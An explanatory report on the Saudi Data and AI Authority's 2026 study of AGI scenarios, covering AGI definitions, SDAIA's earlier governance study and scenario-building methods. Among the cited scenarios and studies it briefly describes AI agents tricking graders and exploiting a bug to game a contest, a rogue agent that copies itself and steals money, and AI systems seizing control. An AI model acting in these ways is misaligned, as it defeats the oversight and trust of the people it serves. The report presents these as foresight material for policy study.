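# The Saudi Data and AI Authority's 2026 study of how artificial general intelligence could develop

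## The study, its publisher and what it means by AGI

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) is the government body responsible for Saudi Arabia's data and AI policy. In July 2026, news outlets covered its study of scenarios for the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people can. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, not necessarily the most likely one.

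The news comes from Asharq Al-Awsat's *دعوة سعودية للشراكة الدولية لسد الفجوات* (2026), an article of 8 July in the Saudi-owned pan-Arab daily. Its headline combines the SDAIA study with a Saudi call for international partnership to close gaps in AI. The call was part of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was meeting in Geneva that week, and it came from a different part of the government. MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Calls for Global Partnership to Bridge AI Gaps* (2026), a 7 July release from the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, attributes it to the communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha. SDAIA's president was also in Geneva, and SDAIA may have timed the study for the meeting, but the shared headline is the only evidence of a link.

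### The public record of the study

As of early December 2026, that headline is the only traceable record of the study. The study's exact title, date of issue, length, language and authors are unknown, and no text from SDAIA or release from the state-run Saudi Press Agency has surfaced. A public text may well exist, though, since SDAIA keeps a Research Library on its website and posted its full report on agentic AI (systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) there. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Highlights Dimensions, Developments, Global Landscape of Agentic AI* noted this and linked to the file.

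An Arabic search for the study may need to cover two word orders. The headline uses "الذكاء العام الاصطناعي" (literally "intelligence, general, artificial"), while the more common phrase puts "artificial" before "general". Asharq Al-Awsat also put the Arabic for "development of artificial general intelligence" in quotation marks, which suggests that the phrasing is SDAIA's own and perhaps part of the title.

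The headline could refer to an older SDAIA study, but a new study or a thorough update of the old one seems more likely. The older study, "Foresight on the Governance of Artificial General Intelligence: Current Landscape and Future Prospects", is described in Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Study Discloses Revolution of Artificial General Intelligence*, an undated article that was online by October 2025. The study's title would suit work on scenarios, since foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to test decisions made now. But the article covers regulation, economic opportunity and expert timelines, and doesn't mention scenarios. A daily paper would also be unlikely to put a study some nine months old in a headline. Either way, the older study is the best available evidence of how SDAIA uses the term AGI.

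### The Saudi Data and AI Authority

Saudi Arabia founded SDAIA in 2019. Its powers come from Cabinet Resolution No. 292 of late December 2019 (27/4/1441 in the Islamic calendar). According to the law firm Gowling WLG's guide, *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, the resolution gave SDAIA the leading national role in data and AI, with responsibility for rules, supervision, development and coordination between sectors. The Saudi daily Okaz, summarising SDAIA's statute, lists "foresight capabilities" among the things it must provide, so a study of AGI scenarios is part of its ordinary work.

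Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs SDAIA's board, according to an Okaz report on the kingdom's AI rankings. Its president is Abdullah bin Sharaf Al-Ghamdi. Okaz reports that he held talks with the head of the International Labour Organization and Germany's digital minister at the Geneva dialogue. SDAIA is so close to the top of the Saudi state that a warning in one of its studies could easily reach the person able to act on it, but it cannot be a detached critic of the kingdom's AI plans because it helps write them and carry them out.

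SDAIA both makes rules and runs operations. Its spokesman, Saeed Al-Shahrani, told the business daily Al-Eqtisadiah (*سدايا*, 2026) that the kingdom began work on AI ethics principles in 2021 and issued them in 2022. In April 2026 SDAIA added a National Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework, which Gowling WLG calls the first national guide to set out a single approach to finding, assessing, treating and monitoring AI risks. SDAIA also runs a platform that links data from more than 60 government entities while leaving it in each entity's own systems, according to MCIT.

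SDAIA also promotes Saudi AI. On the day of the Asharq Al-Awsat headline, it was one of the Saudi bodies on the programme for *The Future of AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026), a session hosted by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The session presented the kingdom as an emerging global hub for AI.

SDAIA publishes studies regularly. It has a general department of studies, whose director, Mohammed Al-Awad, spoke for it at a Geneva summit covered by Okaz (2025). An earlier report reviewed AI in the kingdom from 2019 to 2023, and Al-Ghamdi presented it in person, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA President Unveils 'State of AI in Saudi Arabia' Report*. A report on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) followed in June 2025. The file of the agentic AI report is dated July 2025, and the study of AGI governance was out by that October. Within months, SDAIA's subjects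 had moved from AI products already on sale to systems that did not yet exist. SDAIA returned to the subject of national standing in November 2026 with a study that ranks Saudi Arabia third in the world for growth in AI talent, according to Akhbaar 24's *المملكة الثالثة عالميًا في نمو كفاءات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

These documents are meant to persuade as well as inform. According to Riyadh Daily, the agentic AI report closes by tying the technology to Vision 2030, the state plan to make the economy less dependent on oil. The AGI governance study includes praise for the kingdom's digital infrastructure. An Arabic academic article on SDAIA's communications, *الجهود الاتصالية للهيئة السعودية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي*, examined its AI ethics documents from 2024 and 2025 and found that they seek legitimacy by making AI familiar to the public, associating it with values such as fairness and privacy,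 and presenting SDAIA's rules as the proper way to govern it. This finding applies only loosely to foresight studies, which are a different genre from ethics guidelines. It is still a reason to ask whether any SDAIA scenario could embarrass the kingdom, because a set in which Saudi Arabia always does well would be of little use for planning.

### Definitions of AGI

SDAIA's definition of AGI in the 2026 study is not on record. According to Riyadh Daily, the older study describes AGI as a level of AI "expected to perform tasks similarly to humans" and places it between artificial narrow intelligence and artificial superintelligence. Artificial narrow intelligence does particular tasks, while artificial superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive work.

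This definition does not specify how many tasks the system must manage, how well it must do them, or whether it is being compared with experts or laypeople. The Millennium Project's foresight study *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) set a stricter standard. It required a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel, complex problems, with strategies as good as a human's or better. A system that matched people at every desk job would still not meet that standard if it needed a person to start each step.

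*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes grading AI systems on two axes instead of using a single threshold. Generality is either narrow (a defined task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). Performance has six levels, and levels 2 to 4 compare the system with skilled adults.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example given in 2023 |
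|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | a calculator |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the spelling and grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue |
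| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated no general AI system above "Emerging", the level where they placed chatbots such as ChatGPT. On their scale, superintelligence is level 5 performance combined with generality. The two axes also accommodate a machine that is superhuman at chess but has no general ability, which is hard to classify under the three-class scheme.

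Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so a system that lacks even one of them does not qualify.

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra shows how much these definitions differ. In September 2026, after its release, senior figures at OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, and compares the model with tests that researchers have proposed. One is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the system must work out the goal and the rules without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the test's organisers use for every model, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It also needed fewer actions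 than the median human.

Under the loose wording of SDAIA's older study, Astra has a good claim to be AGI already, because it performs a task meant to probe general intelligence about as well as people do, or better. The Morris scale gives a grade instead of a yes or no. The ARC-AGI-3 result points to level 2 or higher in learning new skills, but the scale covers a wide range of tasks, and one benchmark cannot settle the overall grade. Astra is not AGI by Hassabis's definition. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, in *'It's Soon'*, that he expected AGI within two to three years, so he did not consider Astra to be AGI. None of the definitions addresses whether a model's working memory counts as part of the system, though Astra's two scores make it look patchy or near perfect depending on that choice.

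Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, notes that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. This matters for a study of scenarios because "AGI arrives in 2030" could describe a modest event or an upheaval, depending on the definition. Experts probably disagree about dates partly because they define AGI differently.

### Scenarios and forecasts

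A forecast is a claim about what will happen or when, usually with a date or a probability. SDAIA has also published forecasts. Saudi Gazette's *SDAIA* (2025) leads with one from the report on generative AI, that spending on the technology will reach $202 billion by 2028. In 2029, anyone will be able to compare that figure with actual spending.

A scenario can fairly be judged by whether its steps are consistent with one another and whether reading it would change a minister's decisions, but not by whether it comes true. For example, *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes one called "Plateau", in which AI runs into technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. If AI does not plateau, that does not mean the scenario has failed.

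The range of forecasts in the older SDAIA study is a good reason for a government to want scenarios. According to Riyadh Daily, some experts in the study expect AGI by 2030 and others between 2040 and 2060. If a ministry planned for about 2040 as a compromise and AGI arrived by 2030, its retraining schemes and safety rules would come ten years late. If AGI arrived in 2060, the ministry would have spent money two decades early on equipment that would be obsolete by then. With scenarios, it can test a decision it faces now, such as how much to commit to data centres, against both an early and a late arrival. A choice that works in both cases is worth making before anyone knows the date. If a choice pays off only in the early case, the ministry can at least limit its commitment to match the risk.

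Scenarios are also politically convenient, because officials can describe a future they do not want or do not expect without the government appearing to endorse it. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) carries the line "This is not a statement of policy" directly under its title. A similar separation from policy could be useful to the Saudi authority, because the prime minister chairs its board.

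Scenarios date quickly. The British office first developed its set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and released a new version in June 2026. A set without probabilities also gives a finance ministry no help in choosing which future to insure against first, so readers tend to supply their own odds, often favouring the most vivid story. Some scenario studies therefore include some forecasting. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a German framework for the next 36 months, is described as "not a prediction, but preparation across plausible futures", but it also weighs rival projections of how fast AI will progress and revises its assessment as news comes in. If SDAIA attached odds to its scenarios, its study is partly a forecast, and readers can later judge SDAIA on how accurate those odds were.

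## What the SDAIA study says

This report was written without the text of SDAIA's July 2026 study, so the study's recommendations and the names, events, dates and odds of its scenarios are unknown. The only clues are in the Asharq Al-Awsat headline, because the summary beneath it covers only the Geneva dialogue. SDAIA's 2025 study of AGI governance received much fuller coverage and is the best guide to how SDAIA thinks about AGI.

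### What the headline shows about the scenarios

The relevant half of the headline reads "ودراسة من «سدايا» ترصد سيناريوهات «تطور الذكاء العام الاصطناعي»", or "and a study from SDAIA charts scenarios for 'the development of artificial general intelligence'". The study probably contains at least three scenarios, because the headline uses the ordinary plural and Arabic has a separate form for two.

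The verb ترصد, translated here as "charts", can also mean "observes", "tracks" or "records", so it could describe a study that collects other people's scenarios or one that builds its own. Original scenarios would show much more clearly than a survey of existing work which futures Saudi officials thought worth planning for. But a sub-editor may have chosen the verb, so it doesn't establish which kind of study this is.

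The headline's word for "development", تطور, also means "evolution". This suggests that the scenarios are mainly about how the technology itself could develop, for example how quickly AI becomes general. They may still cover effects on jobs or security that the headline doesn't mention.

### SDAIA's 2025 study of AGI governance

Two English-language articles describe the 2025 study, one in Riyadh Daily and the other Leaders MENA's *SDAIA Study Highlights the Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence*. They make almost the same points, so they probably draw on the same press release, and their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Their differences probably come from editing or translation, but some change the meaning.

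News reports differ on how the study defines AGI. Riyadh Daily describes it as AI that performs "tasks similarly to humans", while Leaders MENA describes it as AI capable of "performing intellectual tasks at a human level". The second version sets a standard of performance and leaves out physical work, so a system could qualify without being able to control a robot. SDAIA was more specific about agentic AI in a report the same year. According to Riyadh Daily, that report lists six core capabilities, including perception, reasoning, learning, action-taking and communication, which an evaluator could at least begin to test.

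SDAIA expects AGI to bring large opportunities in automation, economic growth and scientific discovery, and considers how it could change development, the economy and healthcare. The experts it cites expect breakthroughs only "with the right strategies". Neither article estimates the gains or identifies who would receive them. Both present automation only as an opportunity, but a government with a young workforce would also want to know which jobs automation might eliminate.

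SDAIA cites Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States, as evidence that the world is taking AGI seriously. Riyadh Daily describes the project as about $500 billion "allocated for AGI development", which is too strong. When OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, its backers intended to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years, but had not already set the money aside. Data centres also run products that people use today, so the figure is better evidence of demand for computing power than of commitment to AGI. A single American project also can't show much about global commitment.

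**Risks.** The only risk that either article reports is that AI will advance quickly without adequate regulation. This leaves open what harm the regulation should prevent, so there is no way to judge whether a given set of rules is adequate. A government might need retraining schemes and a wider tax base to deal with mass unemployment, but those measures wouldn't help with a system that people can no longer control. For that, the government would need tests before release and a reliable way to shut the system down.

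SDAIA's survey found that countries govern AI differently and that no framework deals specifically with AGI. SDAIA concludes that regulators need to coordinate, and Leaders MENA's article stresses that this is urgent. Neither article explains why the differences matter. The most likely reason is that strict rules in one country do little good if a developer can build the same system in a country with weaker rules and sell access to it over the internet.

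The lack of an AGI framework is a less convincing reason for alarm. General AI rules can apply to a powerful model whether or not anyone calls it AGI. A law specific to AGI would need a legal definition, and developers would have an incentive to argue that their systems fell just short of it. Saudi Arabia's own main instruments, the 2022 ethics principles and the April 2026 risk management framework, also cover AI as a whole. AGI-specific rules make more sense if AGI brings dangers that weaker systems don't, but the coverage leaves out whether it does.

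**Recommendations.** The call for coordinated regulation is the closest thing to a recommendation in either article. Neither article specifies which body should do the coordinating, whether the rules should be binding, or what Saudi Arabia should do first. The full study may well go further, since SDAIA's agentic AI report included a roadmap for bringing that technology into different sectors.

The value of the study's call to "coordinate" depends on which of its expert timelines is right. If AGI arrives by 2030, governments have about five years from the study's release to agree on something, which favours modest steps such as sharing safety tests and accident reports. If it arrives between 2040 and 2060, they have time to negotiate a treaty and set up an inspectorate. The recommendation fits both cases, so it doesn't help officials choose between them.

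The two articles also differ on Saudi Arabia's role. Riyadh Daily describes the kingdom as developing frameworks "aligned with global trends", which makes it a willing follower, while Leaders MENA credits it with "leadership in crafting policies". Riyadh Daily's description doesn't fit well with the rest of the study, because if approaches vary and nobody has an AGI framework, there is no clear trend to align with.

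Later, in September 2026, SDAIA's spokesman, Al-Shahrani, told Al-Eqtisadiah that Saudi Arabia no longer concentrates only on adopting AI and has become one of the main countries developing frameworks for its ethics and governance. He called the kingdom's ethics principles pioneering. They were early, but by his own dates they came out in 2022, after UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, had adopted its principles in late 2021.

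Interest in coordination has also continued. The newspaper published Al-Shahrani's remarks during a four-day forum on AI ethics in Riyadh, where governments and international organisations were to discuss a more consistent international approach to AI risks. The 2025 study recommended something similar, though the forum was about AI in general.

### How clear the 2025 timelines are

A good set of scenarios should cover the main possibilities without overlapping and let an observer tell which one is coming true. Nobody can check the 2026 scenarios against this standard without the study's text. The expert timelines in the 2025 study are the closest SDAIA is known to have come to setting out alternative futures, but they would make a poor basis for a set of scenarios.

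Experts who expect AGI before 2030 and those who expect it after 2040 could both be right if they define AGI differently.

Both ranges also exclude 2035 and the possibility that AGI arrives after 2060 or never. A ministry that made one plan for each range would have no plan for most of the 2030s. This gap matters because AGI could easily arrive a few years later than the early forecasts.

A date for AGI also doesn't show who will have the technology. The Centre for Future Generations places its five scenarios along two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is, although it says that neither is precisely defined. Concentration matters a great deal to Saudi Arabia, which buys much of its advanced technology abroad. If a single American company had AGI in 2030, Saudi Arabia would have to accept that company's terms and US export rules,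 whereas it could choose among suppliers if dozens of companies were selling it.

Riyadh Daily and Leaders MENA describe the study's timelines differently, which affects whether an observer could tell which one was coming true. According to Riyadh Daily, some experts anticipate the "realization" of AGI by 2030, a claim that could be proved false if people agree on a test. According to Leaders MENA, they expect only "progress" by then, which is almost certain to happen. The Centre's "Plateau" scenario contains a more useful claim, that models in 2026 still fumble basic reasoning tasks. Readers can already check this, and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 counts against it. The appliedAI Institute uses AI to monitor news for signals of which of its three projections is holding up, and its experts review the results. The coverage of SDAIA's study mentions no such signals.

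### Whether the 2026 study is new

The 2025 and 2026 studies can be compared on only a few points. The 2025 study is about how to govern AGI, and it treats the route to AGI as a question of when it will arrive, on which experts differ. The 2026 headline is about the route itself. The 2025 coverage reports two groups of dates, while the 2026 study apparently has several scenarios. There is nothing from 2026 to compare on the definition of AGI, its benefits and risks, the recommendations or Saudi Arabia's role.

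The 2026 study could be a reissue of the older one, described loosely in the headline. A sub-editor could have turned "Future Prospects" and a range of expert dates into "scenarios for the development of AGI". But the dates fall into two groups, which would call for Arabic's dual form, used for two things, and the headline uses the plural. The headline also omits governance, the older study's main subject.

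A revised edition is more plausible than a plain reissue, but an update of SDAIA's governance study would probably still be about governance. The British Government Office for Science, for example, kept the focus on 2030 when it updated its scenarios.

The 2026 study is most likely a new work. It may be a loose sequel that takes up the disagreement over dates that the older study left open. A preface or a reference list in the 2026 text would probably settle the question.

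SDAIA finished the study before the claims of September 2026 that AGI had arrived, so its starting point would already be dated, even though the study is new. If every scenario begins with AGI still some years away, SDAIA will have to either revise the scenarios or explain why it rejects those claims. To explain that, it would need a more exact definition of AGI than the one it gave in 2025.

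## How scenarios for AGI are built

How SDAIA built its scenarios is unknown. One established method is morphological analysis, in which planners list the forces that matter, give each a few possible values, and look at every combination. The Centre for Future Generations used this method for its own AI scenarios, and says Norwegian security planners and the British Government Office for Science have used it too.

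### The method, with a worked example

Building scenarios starts with choosing a decision to inform and a period to cover. These narrow the question, since almost anything could affect the answer to one as broad as "What will AI do?" For example, a government that imports its chips might want to know how much to spend on data centres by 2035. Its planners might choose four drivers, the forces that determine which scenario occurs, and give each three possible values.

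| Driver | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | plateau, steady, runaway |
| Developers at the frontier | one, a few, dozens |
| Chip exports | free, licensed, blocked |
| International limits on AI development | none, voluntary, binding |

"Runaway" here means AI speeds up AI research, so progress keeps accelerating. "Binding" means limits that are strict enough and enforced well enough to prevent that.

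Three values for each of four drivers give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Nobody wants to read 81 stories, and many of them would make no sense. The planners therefore look for pairs of values that can't occur together, since one bad pair eliminates every combination that contains it. There are 54 pairs to check, and they might strike out six:

- Plateau and one developer: rivals would catch up with a leader that had stalled.
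- Plateau and blocked exports: few governments would keep up a costly ban over a technology that had stopped improving.
- Plateau and binding limits: countries would feel too little alarm to agree on them.
- Runaway and dozens of developers: whoever automated research first would leave the others behind.
- Runaway and binding limits: the definitions contradict each other.
- Dozens of developers and blocked exports: most of the developers couldn't get chips.

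If progress plateaus, each of the other drivers has two possible values left, which gives 8 combinations. With steady progress, 24 of the 27 combinations remain, because the three that pair dozens of developers with blocked exports are excluded. Runaway progress leaves two values for developers, three for exports and two for limits, which gives 12 combinations. In total, 44 of the 81 combinations remain.

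That is a modest cut compared with those Ritchey (2022) reports in *General Morphological Analysis*, where consistency checks can reduce a typical set of combinations by 90% or even 99%. The difference arises mainly because the example has so few drivers. A combination of four drivers contains only six pairs, while a combination of nine contains 36, and a single inconsistent pair rules out the whole combination. If a ninth of all pairs failed at random, about half the combinations would survive with four drivers, but only one or two in a hundred with nine.

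Ritchey distinguishes logical contradictions from combinations that are implausible on the evidence. Of the six bans, only the one on combining runaway progress with binding limits rests on a logical contradiction. The other five are judgements about the world, and a sensible critic could dispute any of them. Ritchey also allows normative constraints, which rest on values, but warns planners to use them with care and label them clearly. If a ministry excluded every future it disliked without saying so, the remaining scenarios would be of no use to it.

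To choose from the 44, the planners ask which futures would change the decision. If exports are blocked and progress runs away, a new data centre stands empty whether there is one leading developer or a few, so a single story can cover both cases. Three scenarios might be enough:

- **Slow and open:** plateau, dozens of developers, free exports, no limits.
- **Steady and licensed:** steady progress, a few developers, licensed exports, voluntary limits.
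- **Fast and shut:** runaway progress, one developer, blocked exports, no limits.

The planners then write out each combination year by year. This is another check, because a combination can pass every pair test and still have no believable route from the present. Finally, they try out their policies.

| Policy | Slow and open | Steady and licensed | Fast and shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | overpays for capacity | pays off | has halls but no chips |
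| Build in stages | stops after the first stage | runs short for a while | loses only the first stage |
| Rent capacity abroad | cheap | works, on the supplier's terms | supplier may cut it off |

Building in stages avoids the worst outcome in every scenario, though it may not be the best choice in any of them. If the planners had kept only the first two scenarios, building everything now would have seemed a reasonable risk.

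### From 25 parameters to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations followed much the same steps for *Advanced AI: Possible futures*, published in July 2025. It started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, though its published lists contain only 22. It kept nine and dropped those that mainly cause or result from the others. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. This is reasonable as causal reasoning, but it leaves a labour ministry's chief worry out of the core parameters.

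Each of the nine questions has a yes-or-no answer, usually based on a threshold. AI research counts as automated if AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. A developer is a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors. An international safety agreement counts if it includes at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, the EU and China. These definitions are far easier to check than "fast" or "concentrated", although a 2.9-fold speed-up gets the same answer as no speed-up.

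Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations. The Centre narrowed them down by looking at pairs and triplets, and some of its cuts matter. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, cause no large-scale harm. Such a future may be one of the best available to a country without a leading AI company. The Centre omitted it "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policymakers and the set had to stay manageable.

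The Centre also ruled out any future with both a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead over China, unless there is a treaty. These two conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American. But a "narrow" lead means the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, which, read literally, includes being behind. The rule therefore also excludes a future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead, and none of the five final scenarios puts China clearly in front.

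The team grouped the remaining combinations into ten narratives and showed drafts to 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, excluding people with direct ties to the AI industry. In the first draft, a US–China arms race led to acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, tense stand-off was just as plausible, so the Centre wrote both endings. The final set has five scenarios with two endings each.

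| Scenario | What happens | Two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Training data runs short, AI agents learn to trick their graders, and investment dries up | Cheap local AI spreads; or hackers strip the safeguards from an open model |
| Big AI | A few US companies sell capable agents and lock in their customers | European open models keep some competition alive; or the companies use Europe's dependence against it |
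| Diplomacy | A rogue agent copies itself and steals about $140,000, which alarms governments | A treaty licenses advanced AI; or a US–China deal weakens while safety research lags |
| Arms race | The US and China run secret state-backed projects | War over Taiwan; or a stand-off between three blocs |
| Take-off | AI takes over AI research | Abundance under AI management; or AI systems seize control |

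The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which contains the full scenarios, mentions the Middle East only in passing. In the Plateau scenario, Middle Eastern investors back European AI projects, and in the Diplomacy scenario, a crisis in the region distracts Washington and Beijing. SDAIA could use the same method, but it would have to write the Saudi part itself.

The Centre draws five lessons for policy:

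- AI may accelerate its own progress.
- A future without disruption is unlikely.
- Technical safeguards will come under growing pressure.
- AI may concentrate power.
- Openness needs strong defences.

The Centre sorted its scenarios by two variables, faster progress and concentrated power, so their appearance in the results is not a finding. The claim about disruption has better support, because the Centre argues that wide use of existing AI would be enough to change work and culture.

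The lessons cover areas that need attention, but readers have to test particular policies themselves. For example, a government that plans to rely on free open-weight models would find plenty in Plateau and very capable ones in Take-off. But the supply shrinks in the other three scenarios. In Big AI the US restricts the largest open models, in Diplomacy the US and China ban open models above a set size, and in Arms race China's AI companies stop releasing theirs. Attackers can also use open models where they remain available. In Take-off, terrorists use one to plan an attack with an engineered virus. So the government would need a second supplier as well as the cyber and biological defences that the Centre recommends.

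### Reasoning from routes and bottlenecks

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report first issued in June 2026 and revised that November, examines how AI could get from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It takes AGI, where many scenarios end, as given. The report defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

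They describe four routes: more compute, data and larger models; a new kind of algorithm; large groups of AGI agents organised like companies or markets; and AI that improves AI. These aren't scenarios in the morphological sense, because all four can happen at once and reinforce one another. The group route also complicates any "plateau" scenario, because individual systems could stall at human level while millions of copies working together went well beyond it.

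Genewein and colleagues then set each obstacle against the forces that might overcome it.

| Bottleneck | What might offset it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | synthetic data, simulations, learning by trial and error |
| Money, chips and energy can't keep up | income from AI, greater efficiency |
| Today's neural networks aren't enough | new methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | AI researchers |
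| AI can't form new concepts of its own | groups of AIs, learning directly from the physical world |
| Nobody can reliably grade superhuman AI | AI that helps to write and run the tests |
| Governments or the public slow AI down | economic and military competition |

The entry on research, for example, covers the bottleneck that arises if progress requires more and more researchers. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (hardware growth multiplied by better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. After a little over a year at that rate, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money. They conclude that this bottleneck is perhaps only minor, although AI researchers would still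 have to wait for experiments to finish.

The grading problem looks harder to dismiss, because AI that improves AI could stall or get worse if developers can't tell real progress from cheating. In a case study that Genewein and colleagues cite, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference found a bug that let them replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents tried to alert the organisers, which gives a little hope that AI could help to police AI, but they had no way to stop the cheats.

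The report also explains why a single best forecast may not help with decisions. For example, if effective compute grows tenfold a year for ten years, it rises by a factor of 10 billion. If it grows fivefold a year, the total is about a thousand times smaller.

One projection depends less on such guesses. Genewein and colleagues assume that there are no further breakthroughs in what AI can do and that the cost of running it falls by three-quarters each year. A job that needs $1 billion of computing today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Harder jobs might need bigger models, which would reduce the savings. Still, even a government that expects a plateau should probably plan for today's best AI to become very cheap.

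This design is good at showing what to measure and which obstacles deserve research. It gives no dates for AGI and mostly leaves out the effects on society. It also doesn't yet offer a way to tell which scenario is unfolding, though Genewein and colleagues' research agenda includes finding thresholds that would separate one from another. Nearly all of them work for a company that is trying to build AGI, the kind of tie that the Centre excluded from its expert group, which is a reason to check their judgement of which bottlenecks are minor.

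### Deriving wages and output from assumptions

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, March 2024) uses equations to build its scenarios. Its timings are now out of date, but its structure is still useful.

The scenarios divide all human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, preferably measured as the compute a machine needs to do each one. A frontier moves up the ranking as technology improves. Machines or people can do the tasks below it, but only people can do those above it. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds back the whole economy. People who do tasks that machines can't are therefore valuable, as long as there aren't too many people for the tasks that remain.

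The tipping point has a simple formula. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines, buildings and so on) and L the amount of labour. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

If capital and labour are equal, labour loses its advantage when machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, this happens when they can do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91%. Beyond that point, people and machines compete for the same tasks, and the wage falls to what a machine earns. The fall can be sudden. With ten times as much capital, wages climb until machines can do roughly 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%.

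Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation raises Φ and brings the tipping point closer, while investment raises K and pushes it away. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for these two processes.

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Some tasks are always too complex; the share left to people shrinks by 1% a year | Wages keep rising and output grows about 2% a year |
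| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation; growth reaches 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; growth takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, then a long tail of hard tasks | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

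The figures of 5 and 20 years come from an estimate that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. The last scenario is the most useful to a government because it separates a temporary collapse in wages from a permanent one. A country that expected wages to recover might pay for a decade of income support. If it expected them never to recover, it would need a lasting way to share out income from capital. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the same four scenarios, adds that wages may fall even without full automation if automation moves fast enough.

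One advantage of equations is that anyone can change an assumption and see what happens. Korinek and Suh, for example, add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of total output. In the business-as-usual scenario, the most reassuring of the four, wages then peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The scenario's reassuring result therefore depends on leaving out natural limits.

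The model can't show whether AGI will arrive in 5 years or 20, because the user sets the speed of automation. In the basic version, one typical household does all the work and owns all the capital, so if wages collapse, it loses wage income but gains profits. An extension with different kinds of workers is bleaker: a shrinking group of stars earns more and more, while automation devalues the work of most others. The model also leaves out foreign trade, so it can't show how an export ban on chips would affect a country that imports them.

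### Criticisms and replies

**Vivid stories seem more likely than they are.** Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true as told. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. The scenarios in *The future of AI* can lead readers to make this mistake because they contain invented companies, dated crises and the sum that a rogue agent steals.

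The Centre replies that it isn't predicting anything, and that detailed narratives help officials discuss the decisions that lead to each outcome. It also starts several scenarios with the same opening until some event splits them, which helps by reminding readers that one beginning can have many ends. The scenarios' memorable names probably have the opposite effect. Readers can partly protect themselves by asking which details a policy depends on. A plan for rogue agents depends on the theft being possible, but not on whether the agent takes $140,000 or ten times that.

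Authors choose the drivers and which combinations of them to discard. Discarding combinations can decide the result before anyone writes a scenario. The worked example above ruled out combining runaway progress with dozens of developers. That exclusion is debatable, because in the Centre's Take-off scenario powerful open models spread widely even as AI speeds up its own development. Removing the exclusion brings back four combinations, including one in which AI is extremely powerful and available to anyone.

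Scenario builders usually publish their choices about what to include and invite outsiders to criticise them. The Centre did both, so readers can see that China never gets clearly ahead in its scenarios, and another government can add back what it needs. Publishing the choices doesn't make them right, and the Centre concedes that its experts may under-represent some views. If SDAIA's study lists the drivers it rejected, readers can add them back to its scenarios too.

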